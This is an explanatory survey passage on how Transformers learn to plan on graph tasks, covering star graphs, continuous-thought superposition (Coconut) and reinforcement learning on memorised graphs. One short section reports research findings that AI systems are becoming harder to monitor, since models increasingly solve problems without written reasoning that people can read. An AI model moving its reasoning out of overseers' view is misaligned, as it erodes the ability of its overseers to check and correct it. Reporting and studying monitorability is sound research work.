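Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that next-token prediction fails completely on star graphs, while Saparov and colleagues found that small Transformers could look ahead up to 20 steps. Xu and colleagues argue that both results are right. The shortest paths Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had depth 4, one step beyond what a small Transformer can discover without easier examples. Saparov and colleagues mixed easy graphs with hard ones, so their models could learn a single step on the easy graphs and then learn to repeat it. On this account, small Transformers can represent the multi-step search but can't learn it from hard graphs alone.

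The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the amount of training data. Saparov and colleagues used hundreds of millions of examples, while Xu and colleagues trained their small Transformer on 100,000. More data alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Huang and colleagues' eight-layer model still did no better than chance at depth 4 after training on a million graphs, though that is far fewer than 883 million. A cleaner test would train the same model on the same number of graphs, once with a single depth and once with a mixture of depths.

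Huang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, next-token prediction pushes the first layer away from the solution even at depth 2. Xu and colleagues' ordinary Transformer nevertheless learned depth 3 from next-token prediction. The findings are compatible because the proof describes only the direction in which a very restricted model starts to move. But the proof would have been too pessimistic as a prediction of what ordinary Transformers can learn.

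### Newer models

GPT-5.4's seven-step result dates from spring 2026, and models have improved since. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that they had not expected some of these properties to weaken so quickly.

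One of the institute's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved only problems that would take about six minutes.

There is no simple way to convert minutes into steps on a star graph. A 40-minute problem may need a long chain of deductions, but a model might also recognise a trick that a student would have to discover, or try many ideas in parallel. GPT-6 Astra could therefore be much better at such problems without being able to trace a path much further. But the result weakens the case for treating seven steps as a general limit on unwritten reasoning. Xu and colleagues had suggested that if the limit applied beyond planning, models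 might have to write out complex reasoning, where people could read it. Running their test on GPT-6 Astra would be an easy way to find out whether the limit has changed even for star graphs.

### What carried over to language models

Of the small-model results, the course of training carried over best to large models. Xu and colleagues' small Transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy up to chance. It then either jumped suddenly to almost perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs. The Qwen models went through the same two stages during fine-tuning. This similarity is among the better evidence that small models can be used to predict how large ones learn.

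The evidence about the algorithm is weaker, but it suggests that the small Transformer works backwards from the target. When it solved graphs with three or more branches, it put much more of its attention on the correct branch than an even spread would. With four or five branches, its attention moved from the target towards the centre over successive layers. When it failed, its attention was spread evenly.

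Xu and colleagues looked at the language models' mistakes on graphs deeper than those in training. Many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. In the first example, a model would make this mistake by answering 1 instead of 5, as it might if it traced the path back from 8 but stopped too soon. Such mistakes made up 95 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. They were less common in more capable models, and Xu and colleagues suspect that those models use several methods at once.

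An intervention would be more convincing. While a language model solves the example, researchers could replace the vector that holds node 1 with one that holds node 6. If the model works backwards one step at a time, its answer should change from 5 to 3. But it may use a different algorithm. Saparov and colleagues' models seem to merge sets of reachable nodes instead, so small Transformers trained on similar tasks can learn different algorithms.

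The broad claim that next-token prediction can't teach planning did not carry over to large language models. GPT-5.4 was almost always right at depth 4 after seeing three examples, although its earlier training may have included similar problems with the steps written out. Bachmann and Nagarajan had listed this as one way a pretrained model might succeed. A narrower version of their argument has held up better: a model learns little about a long chain of steps if training rewards it only when the whole chain is right. This was true of the small Transformer at depth 4 and still true of GPT-4o at depth 6.

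## Searching many paths at once: superposition in continuous thoughts

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more passes through its layers, but each written token names only one node. A model that writes "3" at a fork has committed to that branch, even if 2 and 5 looked just as good. Dai's first example of an idea that graphs have helped to explore is to avoid this by making the model's next input a vector instead of a word. The vector could stand for several nodes at once.

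### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the method and called it Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, the model's final vector $h_t$ serves only to pick the next token $x_{t+1}$, and that token's own vector $e(x_{t+1})$ becomes the next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the final vector itself:

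$$\text{written step: } \text{input}_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{continuous thought: } \text{input}_{t+1} = h_t.$$

After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, the model returns to ordinary tokens and answers.

Pretrained models have never seen such inputs, so they need further training. Hao and colleagues started with written solutions, then replaced the first step with a thought, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps were left. They scored the model only on how well it predicted the remaining text, so the training pushes thoughts to help with that prediction but doesn't otherwise specify their content.

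Their main test, ProsQA, is a graph puzzle written in words. Sentences such as "Every zumpus is a jompus" are the edges. The question might be whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus, and a path from Eva leads to only one of them. GPT-2 got 97.0 per cent right with continuous thoughts and 77.5 per cent with written steps. On GSM8K's school maths problems, it did better with written steps, getting 42.9 per cent right compared with 34.1 per cent with continuous thoughts.

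To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words early and recorded the probability of each possible next concept. In one puzzle, the most probable concept after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87. Rorpus is reached through a different first step, "grimpus", so the model had apparently kept grimpus as an option while giving lempus a higher probability. Hao and colleagues compared this to breadth-first search, which visits every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. The nodes it has just reached are called the frontier.

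This suggested the frontier superposition hypothesis, that one vector can encode several nodes a search has reached. The probabilities are only weak evidence for it, because any language model spreads its probability over several words when the next word is hard to predict.

### A Transformer built to search this way

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer Transformer can search like this. The prompt lists the graph's edges, each as a source node, a target node and an edge marker, and then gives two candidate nodes and the start node. The model must identify the one candidate that can be reached from the start node.

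Each node $v$ has its own vector $u_v$. These vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, so several can be added together and still be read separately. The weights are set by hand to do the following:

1. In the first layer, each edge marker copies the source and target of its edge into separate parts of its own vector.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge marker whose source it already holds, and adds the targets of those edges to itself.
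3. The feed-forward part removes any node with a very small weight, which is noise from attention to other edges. It gives the remaining nodes equal weight, and the result is rescaled to length one.

If $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable within $c$ steps, the thought after $c$ rounds is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v .$$

Suppose the edges are `1 2 | 1 3 | 2 4 | 3 5 | 5 6 | 7 8`, the start is 1 and the candidates are 6 and 8. The search begins with $u_1$, which matches the edges 1→2 and 1→3. Attention is split between them, giving roughly $u_1 + \tfrac12 u_2 + \tfrac12 u_3$. After the clean-up, the first thought is $(u_1+u_2+u_3)/\sqrt3$. The next two rounds work the same way:

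| | Nodes held | Weight of each | Edges matched in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1→2, 1→3 |
| Thought 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.58 | 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 |
| Thought 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.45 | 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5, 5→6 |
| Thought 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.41 | |

To answer, the model adds some weight to both candidates in the last thought. Node 6 gets weight from both sources, node 8 only from being a candidate, and nodes 1 to 5 only from the thought, so the model answers 6. A model writing out a path would have to choose between 2 and 3 at the start, and 2 leads to a dead end at 4.

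### Fewer steps, but no proof that writing must be slower

This Transformer needs only $D$ thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter (3 in the example, the distance from node 1 to node 6). For a Transformer with a fixed number of layers that uses written steps, the best result Zhu and colleagues could cite is $O(n^2)$ steps, which means the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, $n$.

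That is the number of steps the best known method takes, and someone could still find a faster one. Zhu and colleagues leave a lower bound on the number of written steps to future work. Gu and Fu (2026) call $n^2$ a lower bound in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, but Zhu and colleagues don't claim this. On graphs with few edges, even a written depth-first search takes far fewer than $n^2$ steps.

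Counting steps also overstates the continuous method's advantage, because each of its steps carries more information. A written token identifies one of $n$ nodes, while a continuous thought in this construction records whether the search has reached each node. This requires longer vectors as the number of possible nodes grows.

### What small models learn

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer Transformer from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps, giving each node its own token. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with continuous thoughts, but about 75 per cent when it wrote out its steps. A 12-layer model that wrote out its steps reached 83 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

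However, the models that wrote out their steps had a harder task. They were trained on correct paths, so they had to pick the right branch at the first fork, the same difficulty that makes models fail on star graphs. Training them to write out a whole search, including dead ends, would have been a fairer comparison.

Inside the model with continuous thoughts, the edge markers attended to their two nodes, as in the construction. The researchers then measured how much attention the second layer paid to each kind of edge:

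| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving nodes not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Leaving reached nodes | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Leaving the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model clearly distinguished reached from unreached nodes, especially in the first two steps. Unlike the construction, though, it didn't weight all reached nodes equally. By the fourth step, it gave several times more attention to the correct path than to the rest of the frontier, so its search was prioritized.

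Training on correct paths could explain this preference, so the researchers trained another model to predict a randomly chosen frontier node at each intermediate stage. It was just as accurate and also came to favour the correct path. These measurements fit the construction well, but the researchers didn't alter a thought to see whether the answer changed.

### How training could produce superposition

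The training data shows one correct path per puzzle, so it isn't obvious why a model would keep track of the others. A follow-up by mostly the same team, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), offers an explanation based on a simplified second layer. Let $\lambda_u$ be the weight of node $u$ in the current thought, and let $\mu$ be how strongly the thought attends to edges that leave the nodes it holds. The weight of node $v$ in the next thought is then

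$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u .$$

If $\mu$ is zero, the search does not advance. If $\mu$ is very large, the nodes with the most incoming edges far outweigh the rest. A node with two incoming edges may get twice the weight of a node with one, and converting the weights to probabilities magnifies the difference.

During training, $\mu$ changes according to

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \propto d_* - F(\mu).$$

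Here $d_*$ is the number of edges that lead from nodes already held to the correct next node, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of this number over all nodes, weighted by the model's current predictions. $F$ increases with $\mu$. At first the model's predictions ignore the edges, so $F$ is low and $\mu$ rises. If some wrong node has more incoming edges than the correct one, $F$ eventually catches up with $d_*$ and $\mu$ stops rising. The model has then learned to follow edges, but not so strongly that it drops the less connected nodes. (On a star graph, every node has at most one incoming edge, so $\mu$ can grow for ever, but then no branch has an advantage to magnify.)

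The team tracked a stand-in for $\mu$ in an ordinary two-layer model. The stand-in rose and levelled off after about 125 passes through the training data, as predicted. Once the model had trained with one and two thoughts, it also attended to the right edges when generating a third and fourth. The proof is narrower than this experiment because it assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy and that attention is linear.

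Gu and Fu studied how much guidance the model needs at intermediate steps. They used random graphs with 50 nodes and a Transformer in which each layer does one round of the search. When training gave every round its own target, the last vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the ideal superposition (1 would be a perfect match). When only the last vector had a target, the similarity was about 0.36. They prove that without intermediate targets, the training signal for earlier layers shrinks with each later round, and shrinks faster on graphs with more edges per node.

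Unsurprisingly, a model learns superposition when each target is a superposition. Its failure when given only a final target is more informative, and it matches what Hao and colleagues found with GPT-2. When they trained with continuous thoughts alone from the start, instead of gradually replacing written steps, accuracy on ProsQA was 76.1 per cent, about the same as with no reasoning at all. Models trained on star graphs had shown the same weakness.

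### Language models without extra training

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether superposition also occurs in language models. They began with Soft Thinking, which requires no training. At each step, it averages the input vectors of the most likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average to the model. If the model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "add" and 40 per cent to "multiply", its next input is a 60–40 mixture of their vectors.

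They ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 500 competition maths problems. With the logit lens, they measured the entropy of its predictions at five layers, where high entropy means that the probability is spread over many tokens. A model that represents several options at once should have higher entropy with mixtures than with ordinary tokens. The entropy was almost identical in the two cases, and in both it fell to nearly zero at the last layer.

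They also replaced individual mixtures with their most likely token and compared the model's internal vectors before and after. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, so the model processed a mixture almost exactly as it processed that token alone.

This is less damning than it sounds, because most of the mixtures consisted almost entirely of one token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as a 95–5 split between two tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the test with equal mixtures of the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens. These mixtures also collapsed in the middle layers to something close to the single most likely token. With equal mixtures of three tokens, QwQ-32B still solved 94.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 97.1 per cent for ordinary decoding.

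Even a model that preserved these mixtures might not be searching. Many of the mixtures combined punctuation marks or prepositions, and uncertainty between "(" and "{" is not uncertainty about which line of reasoning to follow.

### Fine-tuned language models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models on ProsQA with Coconut. Afterwards they removed the continuous thoughts and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two candidates:

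| Model | Written steps | Continuous thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

No model lost more than one point. When the researchers read GPT-2's thoughts with the logit lens, the final answer dominated from the start, whereas a GPT-2 trained on written steps favoured the correct next node first and the answer only at the end. The Coconut model seems to find the answer in a single pass and then carry it through the thoughts. The 17 of 500 test puzzles that it solved only with its thoughts may be exceptions.

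The original Coconut paper already contained a hint of this. Hao and colleagues trained one version with no thoughts and another with a fixed filler token in place of each thought, both with the same gradual removal of written steps. These versions scored 95.5 and 96.6 per cent on ProsQA, compared with 97.0 for full Coconut. Most of the improvement over written reasoning therefore came from the training schedule.

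*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and also looked for signs of breadth-first search. The probability of the correct nodes rose in the same way in the model with filler tokens, which feeds no vector back and so can't be doing the search that Hao and colleagues described. Removing the continuous thoughts from the paper's Coconut model lowered its accuracy on ProsQA only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent.

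On GSM8K, however, removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, so fine-tuned models can come to depend on continuous thoughts. But Aswal and colleagues rarely found more than one intermediate result in a thought on these arithmetic problems. The pattern that looks like a search appears on the other task, where the thoughts hardly matter.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found more variety on GSM8K with a different measure. A fine-tuned GPT-2 did its first step as a continuous thought, and the rest of its written reasoning was then sampled 100 times. The samples contained 18.75 different next steps on average, compared with 3.68 when the first step was written.

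The number of options rose to 20.38 after two thoughts and fell to 15.84 after five, whereas in a breadth-first search it should keep growing with each thought. At least one of the 100 attempts was right for 82 per cent of problems, compared with 62 per cent after a written step, but a majority vote was right for 44 per cent in both cases. We can't tell from these counts whether a thought holds several well-defined options or is just vague.

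### Models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a very different result when they trained small models from scratch on a symbolic version of ProsQA. In a two-layer model, most of the weight in the thoughts was on the correct next node, but a substantial amount was on its wrong neighbours. Without its thoughts, the model's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent.

Those figures come from a single run. Averaged over three runs, accuracy still fell from 96.0 to 30.9 per cent. Both figures without thoughts are well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two candidates. The model had never had to answer without thoughts, so it may have been naming nodes other than the two candidates. Some of the drop could therefore come from the unfamiliar format and not from the loss of a search.

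Deeper models depended less on their continuous thoughts. With eight layers, average accuracy fell only from 83.4 to 67.9 per cent, and with twelve layers from 71.7 to 54.4 per cent, though results varied greatly between the twelve-layer runs. Extra layers may let a model do more of the search in a single pass, which would make a shortcut easier to learn.

### Why pretrained models might not search this way

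Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches models to commit to one token. They gave equal mixtures of random tokens to checkpoints from throughout Pythia-1B's training. Entropy at the last layer was high in early checkpoints and fell steadily as training went on. A version with random weights kept high entropy throughout.

This fits their explanation, but training to predict the next token rewards confident predictions, so entropy at the last layer would fall in any model that was learning, even one whose earlier layers held several options. Their GPT-2 and their small models also differed in more than pretraining. The small models had fewer layers, one token per node and a different version of the Coconut training. Small models that first learned to write out the path, and only then switched to continuous thoughts, still showed superposition, which suggests that next-token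 training isn't the whole cause.

They also found that the length of a model's vectors limits how much it can hold. They compared models with about 15 million parameters each, shortening the vectors as they added layers. Accuracy fell from 96.0 per cent with two layers and 768 numbers per vector to 72.4 per cent with twelve layers and 320 numbers. In a separate test of two-layer models, accuracy was 64.9 per cent with 64 numbers per vector and 91.6 per cent with 384. The graphs had only about 28 nodes, so training needs far more than one dimension per node.

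However, width can't explain the shortcut in GPT-2, because its vectors have 768 numbers, the same as in the small model that relied on its thoughts. The simplest explanation may be that GPT-2 could learn to solve these puzzles without thoughts, so it didn't need to search step by step.

### Training methods that might change this

If shortcuts are the problem, different training might make a pretrained model depend more on its thoughts, even on ProsQA. With ordinary Coconut training, GPT-2's score on this task fell only from 97.8 to 89.0 per cent when Cui and colleagues added strong noise to its thoughts. They report that two changes to the training can together reduce these shortcuts: keeping examples from earlier stages in the data, so that the model doesn't forget how each thought corresponds to a written step, and slightly changing what it has to predict.

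A model can depend on a thought without storing several paths in it, and training it to do one may make it less likely to do the other. Cui and colleagues found that methods with stricter targets for each thought reduced shortcuts but tended to preserve fewer alternatives. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) also reports gains from giving each of GPT-2's thoughts a target, but that target is the single step the thought replaced, so it doesn't train the model to keep alternatives.

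*MUX* (2026) avoids this conflict by training each thought to match a weighted combination of all the tokens in the stretch of reasoning it replaces. Across four language models and 32 combinations of model, training data and maths test, this method outperformed others based on continuous thoughts. It also beat strong alternatives on two search tasks. The paper shows that such a thought can represent several hypotheses and carry out one step of a breadth-first search. This makes it the most promising candidate for frontier superposition in a pretrained model, although it doesn't establish that a trained model relies on this ability.

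The word "superposition" in a paper's title doesn't always mean that the model searches many paths at once. *SuperThoughts* (2026) combines two consecutive tokens of one chain of thought into a single vector, which saves time by halving the number of passes. Both tokens belong to the same path, so the model doesn't explore any alternatives.

### What each position can claim

Supporters of graph tasks can argue that the puzzle made a vague idea testable. Because every node is known, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues could sort a model's predictions into the correct next node, wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. The reasoning in a legal argument can't be sorted as cleanly.

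The evidence on transfer so far favors the critics. The two-layer model and GPT-2 were trained in similar ways on versions of the same puzzle, but only the small model appears to have needed superposition to solve it, so studying that model alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about GPT-2.

The episode supports testing ideas from graph tasks in language models, although Hao and colleagues first saw this pattern in GPT-2, before the proofs and two-layer models. The small models were useful mainly for working out what superposition would look like if it were real, which gave later researchers something specific to look for.

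ProsQA is also a poor test for superposition in pretrained models, since they can solve it without any thoughts. A better test would use graphs too deep for the model to solve in a single pass, and would change what a thought contains instead of deleting it. In the worked example, researchers could subtract node 3 from the first thought. If the model searches as Zhu and colleagues' construction does, node 5 should then be missing from the second thought and node 6 from the third, while node 4 should still appear at the expected step.

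## Why reinforcement learning helps planning: paths in a memorised graph

In Dai's second example, graphs have helped researchers explore how reinforcement learning changes a model's ability to plan. The main theory comes from the in-weights set-up, in which a small model memorises one fixed graph from sample paths.

### What sample paths teach

In *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues simplified a one-layer Transformer until its next step depended on two tables of learned scores. If the path has reached node $i$ and the goal is $t$, the probability of moving to node $k$ is

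$$p(k \mid i,t) = \frac{\exp(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k})}{\sum_\ell \exp(W^M_{i,\ell} + W^V_{t,\ell})}.$$

They prove that training keeps lowering $W^M_{i,k}$ if sample paths leave $i$ but never go directly to $k$. It also keeps lowering $W^V_{t,k}$ if no sample path to $t$ steps to $k$. As a result, $W^M$ records the edges in the data, and $W^V$ records "observed reachability", meaning which nodes the sample paths stepped to on their way to each goal. The first node of a path doesn't count, because the model never has to predict it.

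Suppose a graph has the edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 1→5, and the training text contains these lines, each beginning with the start and the goal:

`1 3 1 2 3`
`2 4 2 3 4`
`1 5 1 5`

The test prompt is `1 4`. A person would join the first two paths and answer 1, 2, 3, 4. If an edge and an observed connection are each worth one point, the model's options at node 1 look like this:

| Next node | Edge from 1 | Seen on the way to 4 | Total |
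|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer ties with a dead end and with two nodes that have no edge from 1. Training longer on the same lines wouldn't help, because none of them includes a step to 2 on the way to 4. Wang and colleagues found that models with six layers and six heads also struggled with such queries. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues' star-graph models chose correct first steps on paths they had never seen, so this limit doesn't apply to every Transformer that stores a graph in its weights.

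Researchers still use this set-up. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026), for example, studies how a model learns to abandon a path after taking an edge that doesn't exist.

### Fine-tuning copies its examples

In *Benefits and Pitfalls*, Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer with a single attention head on a random graph of 100 nodes, where each possible edge had a 15 per cent chance of existing. They used about a fifth of the connected pairs of nodes for training, with ten random-walk paths for each, and kept the rest for testing. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on example answers.

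Let $N_{t,i,k}$ be the number of times the examples go from $i$ to $k$ when the goal is $t$. Wang and colleagues prove that the best possible fit to the examples is

$$p(k \mid i,t) = \frac{N_{t,i,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{t,i,k'}}.$$

If nine out of ten training examples with the same current node and goal continue to one node and the tenth to another, the model should choose between them in the same proportions, even if both routes are equally good. If a combination of current node and goal never occurs, like node 1 with goal 4, any probabilities for the next node fit the data equally well, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't reward the model for joining paths. The proof assumes that predictions depend only on the current node and the goal. The trained models attended mostly to the goal, which supports this assumption.

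### Practising on its own paths

Policy gradient is the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models. The model generates a path $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, a checker gives it a reward $R$, and training minimises

$$\ell = -R \sum_m \log p(u_{m+1} \mid u_m, t).$$

If valid paths get a reward of 1 and invalid paths get 0, only the valid paths contribute to the policy gradient loss, which then equals the fine-tuning loss on those paths. Policy gradient with this reward is therefore fine-tuning on the correct paths that the model itself generated.

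Reinforcement learning helps because the model generates new examples to train on. In the five-node graph, a model that picks randomly among four tied options will step to node 2 about a quarter of the time, and it can already complete the path from there. The checker rewards the resulting sequence, `1 4 1 2 3 4`, which is the example that was missing. After the model trains on it, node 2 scores two points, which breaks the tie.

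In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, reinforcement learning used the same pairs as fine-tuning but let the model find new routes between them. Accuracy on unseen pairs improved, whereas further fine-tuning on the original paths reduced it. However, their theorem implies that fine-tuning on freshly generated correct paths should work just as well, so the improvement comes from exploration rather than the learning rule.

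Exploration also needs some early successes. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies graphs given in the prompt and proves that policy gradient can't feasibly learn to follow long chains unless the training data includes enough simpler ones.

### Down to a single route

Suppose two next nodes are both correct and the model chooses each half the time. In ten attempts, it might choose one of them six times. Training then makes that node slightly more likely, so the model will probably choose it more often in the next ten attempts. Nothing pushes the probabilities back towards an even split.

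Wang and colleagues prove that this drift continues even after the model has stopped making mistakes. Let $U$ be an even split among the correct next nodes and $p_s$ the model's probabilities after $s$ updates. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_s) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_{s+1})\right],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the experiment, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of different correct paths it produced in 100 attempts kept falling until only one was left for each pair. Its accuracy on unseen pairs eventually fell too.

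The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning (the base model). If $\lambda$ is the strength of this KL penalty and $v_k$ is the chance that a path through $k$ turns out to be valid, the probabilities $q(k)$ settle at

$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\, e^{v_k/\lambda}$$

for every node that the model still uses. Suppose the base model gives 60 per cent to a dead end, and any path through A or B is valid:

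| | Correct node A | Correct node B | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Strong penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Weaker penalty ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 74% | 25% | 1% |

The penalty keeps A and B in their original ratio of three to one, but a strong penalty also preserves many of the mistakes. According to the formula, even a tiny penalty should keep the ratio. In the experiments, however, weaker penalties left less diversity, probably because random drift was stronger than the pull towards the base model.

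In another experiment, the model also practised on new pairs. Without a penalty, it learned them well but gradually forgot old pairs that it no longer practised. A very weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.0001$) gave the best balance between learning new pairs and remembering old ones.

### Why Q-learning needs a reward at every step

Q-learning is best known from game-playing programs. Instead of raising the probability of whole successful paths, it learns a score for each step that predicts the reward still to come. The score should equal the immediate reward $r$ plus the best score available from the next node:

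$$Q_t(i,k) = r + \max_{k'} Q_t(k,k').$$

If the only reward comes at the end of a valid path, $r$ is zero for every earlier step. The right-hand side then doesn't depend on the current node $i$, so a step from $i$ to node 3 gets the same score whether or not there is an edge between them. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given goal, the scores of all steps to other nodes become equal. In their experiment, accuracy fell almost to zero.

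They fixed this by giving 1 for reaching the goal and subtracting 1 for every step without an edge. The scores then approach

$$Q_t(i,k) \to A_{i,k} + R_{t,k} - 1,$$

where $A$ and $R$ are the graph's true adjacency and reachability matrices. In the five-node graph, node 2 now scores 1 and nodes 3, 4 and 5 score 0. Whenever several next nodes are correct, they all score 1, so no route crowds out the others. Q-learning can also learn from paths that another model generated.

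With these rewards, Q-learning did better on unseen pairs than policy gradient, but the comparison was uneven because Q-learning's reward depended on whether each edge existed, while policy gradient's depended only on whether the whole path was valid. The proof also requires training to keep trying every combination of goal, current node and next node, which is a million combinations for 100 nodes. A language model could never try every possible next step in every possible text.

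*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It samples each step of a maths solution according to its estimated chance of success, so that the model can still take several routes. It scores steps by their value under a random policy, whereas Q-learning assumes the best choice at every later step.

### The Blocksworld check

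Wang and colleagues present a Blocksworld experiment as confirmation that these effects occur in practice. As in *ALPINE*'s Blocksworld experiment, they trained a small Transformer on the graph of block arrangements, so the experiment doesn't test a language model. The training covered every pair of arrangements, which left no unseen pairs to test. Fine-tuning failed to store some rare edges, and policy gradient and Q-learning both improved the stored graph.

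### Diversity in language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, usually in maths or programming. Researchers often measure its effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty. One of their methods was GRPO, a common form of policy gradient that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem:

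| Test | Attempts | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The trained model was more reliable on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts. The AIME drop is only two problems out of 30, but other tests showed the same pattern. On two of them, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. This closely resembles the graph experiment, where diversity kept falling after accuracy had stopped improving.

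However, Wang and colleagues' theorem about drift covers only a model that no longer makes mistakes, and Chen and colleagues' model still failed on 23 per cent of its attempts at the training problems. While a model makes mistakes, policy gradient has a more systematic bias towards the correct solutions the model already produces most often, because it reinforces them most often. Chance may therefore matter much less in language models than in the theorem. Repeating the training several times from the same base model could test this. If chance decides which solution survives, different runs should often end with different solutions.

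Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a pattern that seems to contradict the graph results. They measured how much the meaning of 16 answers to the same prompt varied, averaged over 15 tasks, at each stage of training Olmo 3 7B. One version learned to write long reasoning ("Think") and another to answer directly ("Instruct"). The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

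| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of diversity came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did little, even in the Think version, which had no KL penalty. The theorem about fine-tuning can explain part of this. If a model copies the frequencies in its examples, it should produce less diverse outputs when those examples are narrow. The Think examples came from only two other models, whereas Wang and colleagues deliberately gave their small model ten random paths for each pair. The stage at which a model loses diversity therefore depends heavily on its fine-tuning data, which the graph experiment didn't vary.

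Karouzos and colleagues also removed the written reasoning before comparing answers, so they could have missed a drop in the number of ways the model reached the same answer. Their average also combines tasks with very different results. On the maths problems of GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. *PRISM* (2026) also found that the effect depends on the task. Reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning raised pass@64 on maths and lowered it on programming.

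### New abilities or more reliable old ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR doesn't give models new reasoning abilities, because the base model could already produce the solutions that the trained model prefers. The five-node graph shows that this depends partly on what counts as a new ability. No training example contains the path from 1 to 4, but a model guessing among four options would have a 94 per cent chance of finding it at least once in ten attempts. By the pass@k standard, reinforcement learning would add almost nothing, even though it would add a new connection to the weights.

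Chen and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but no longer solved a larger number of others. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems occasionally, since a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time.

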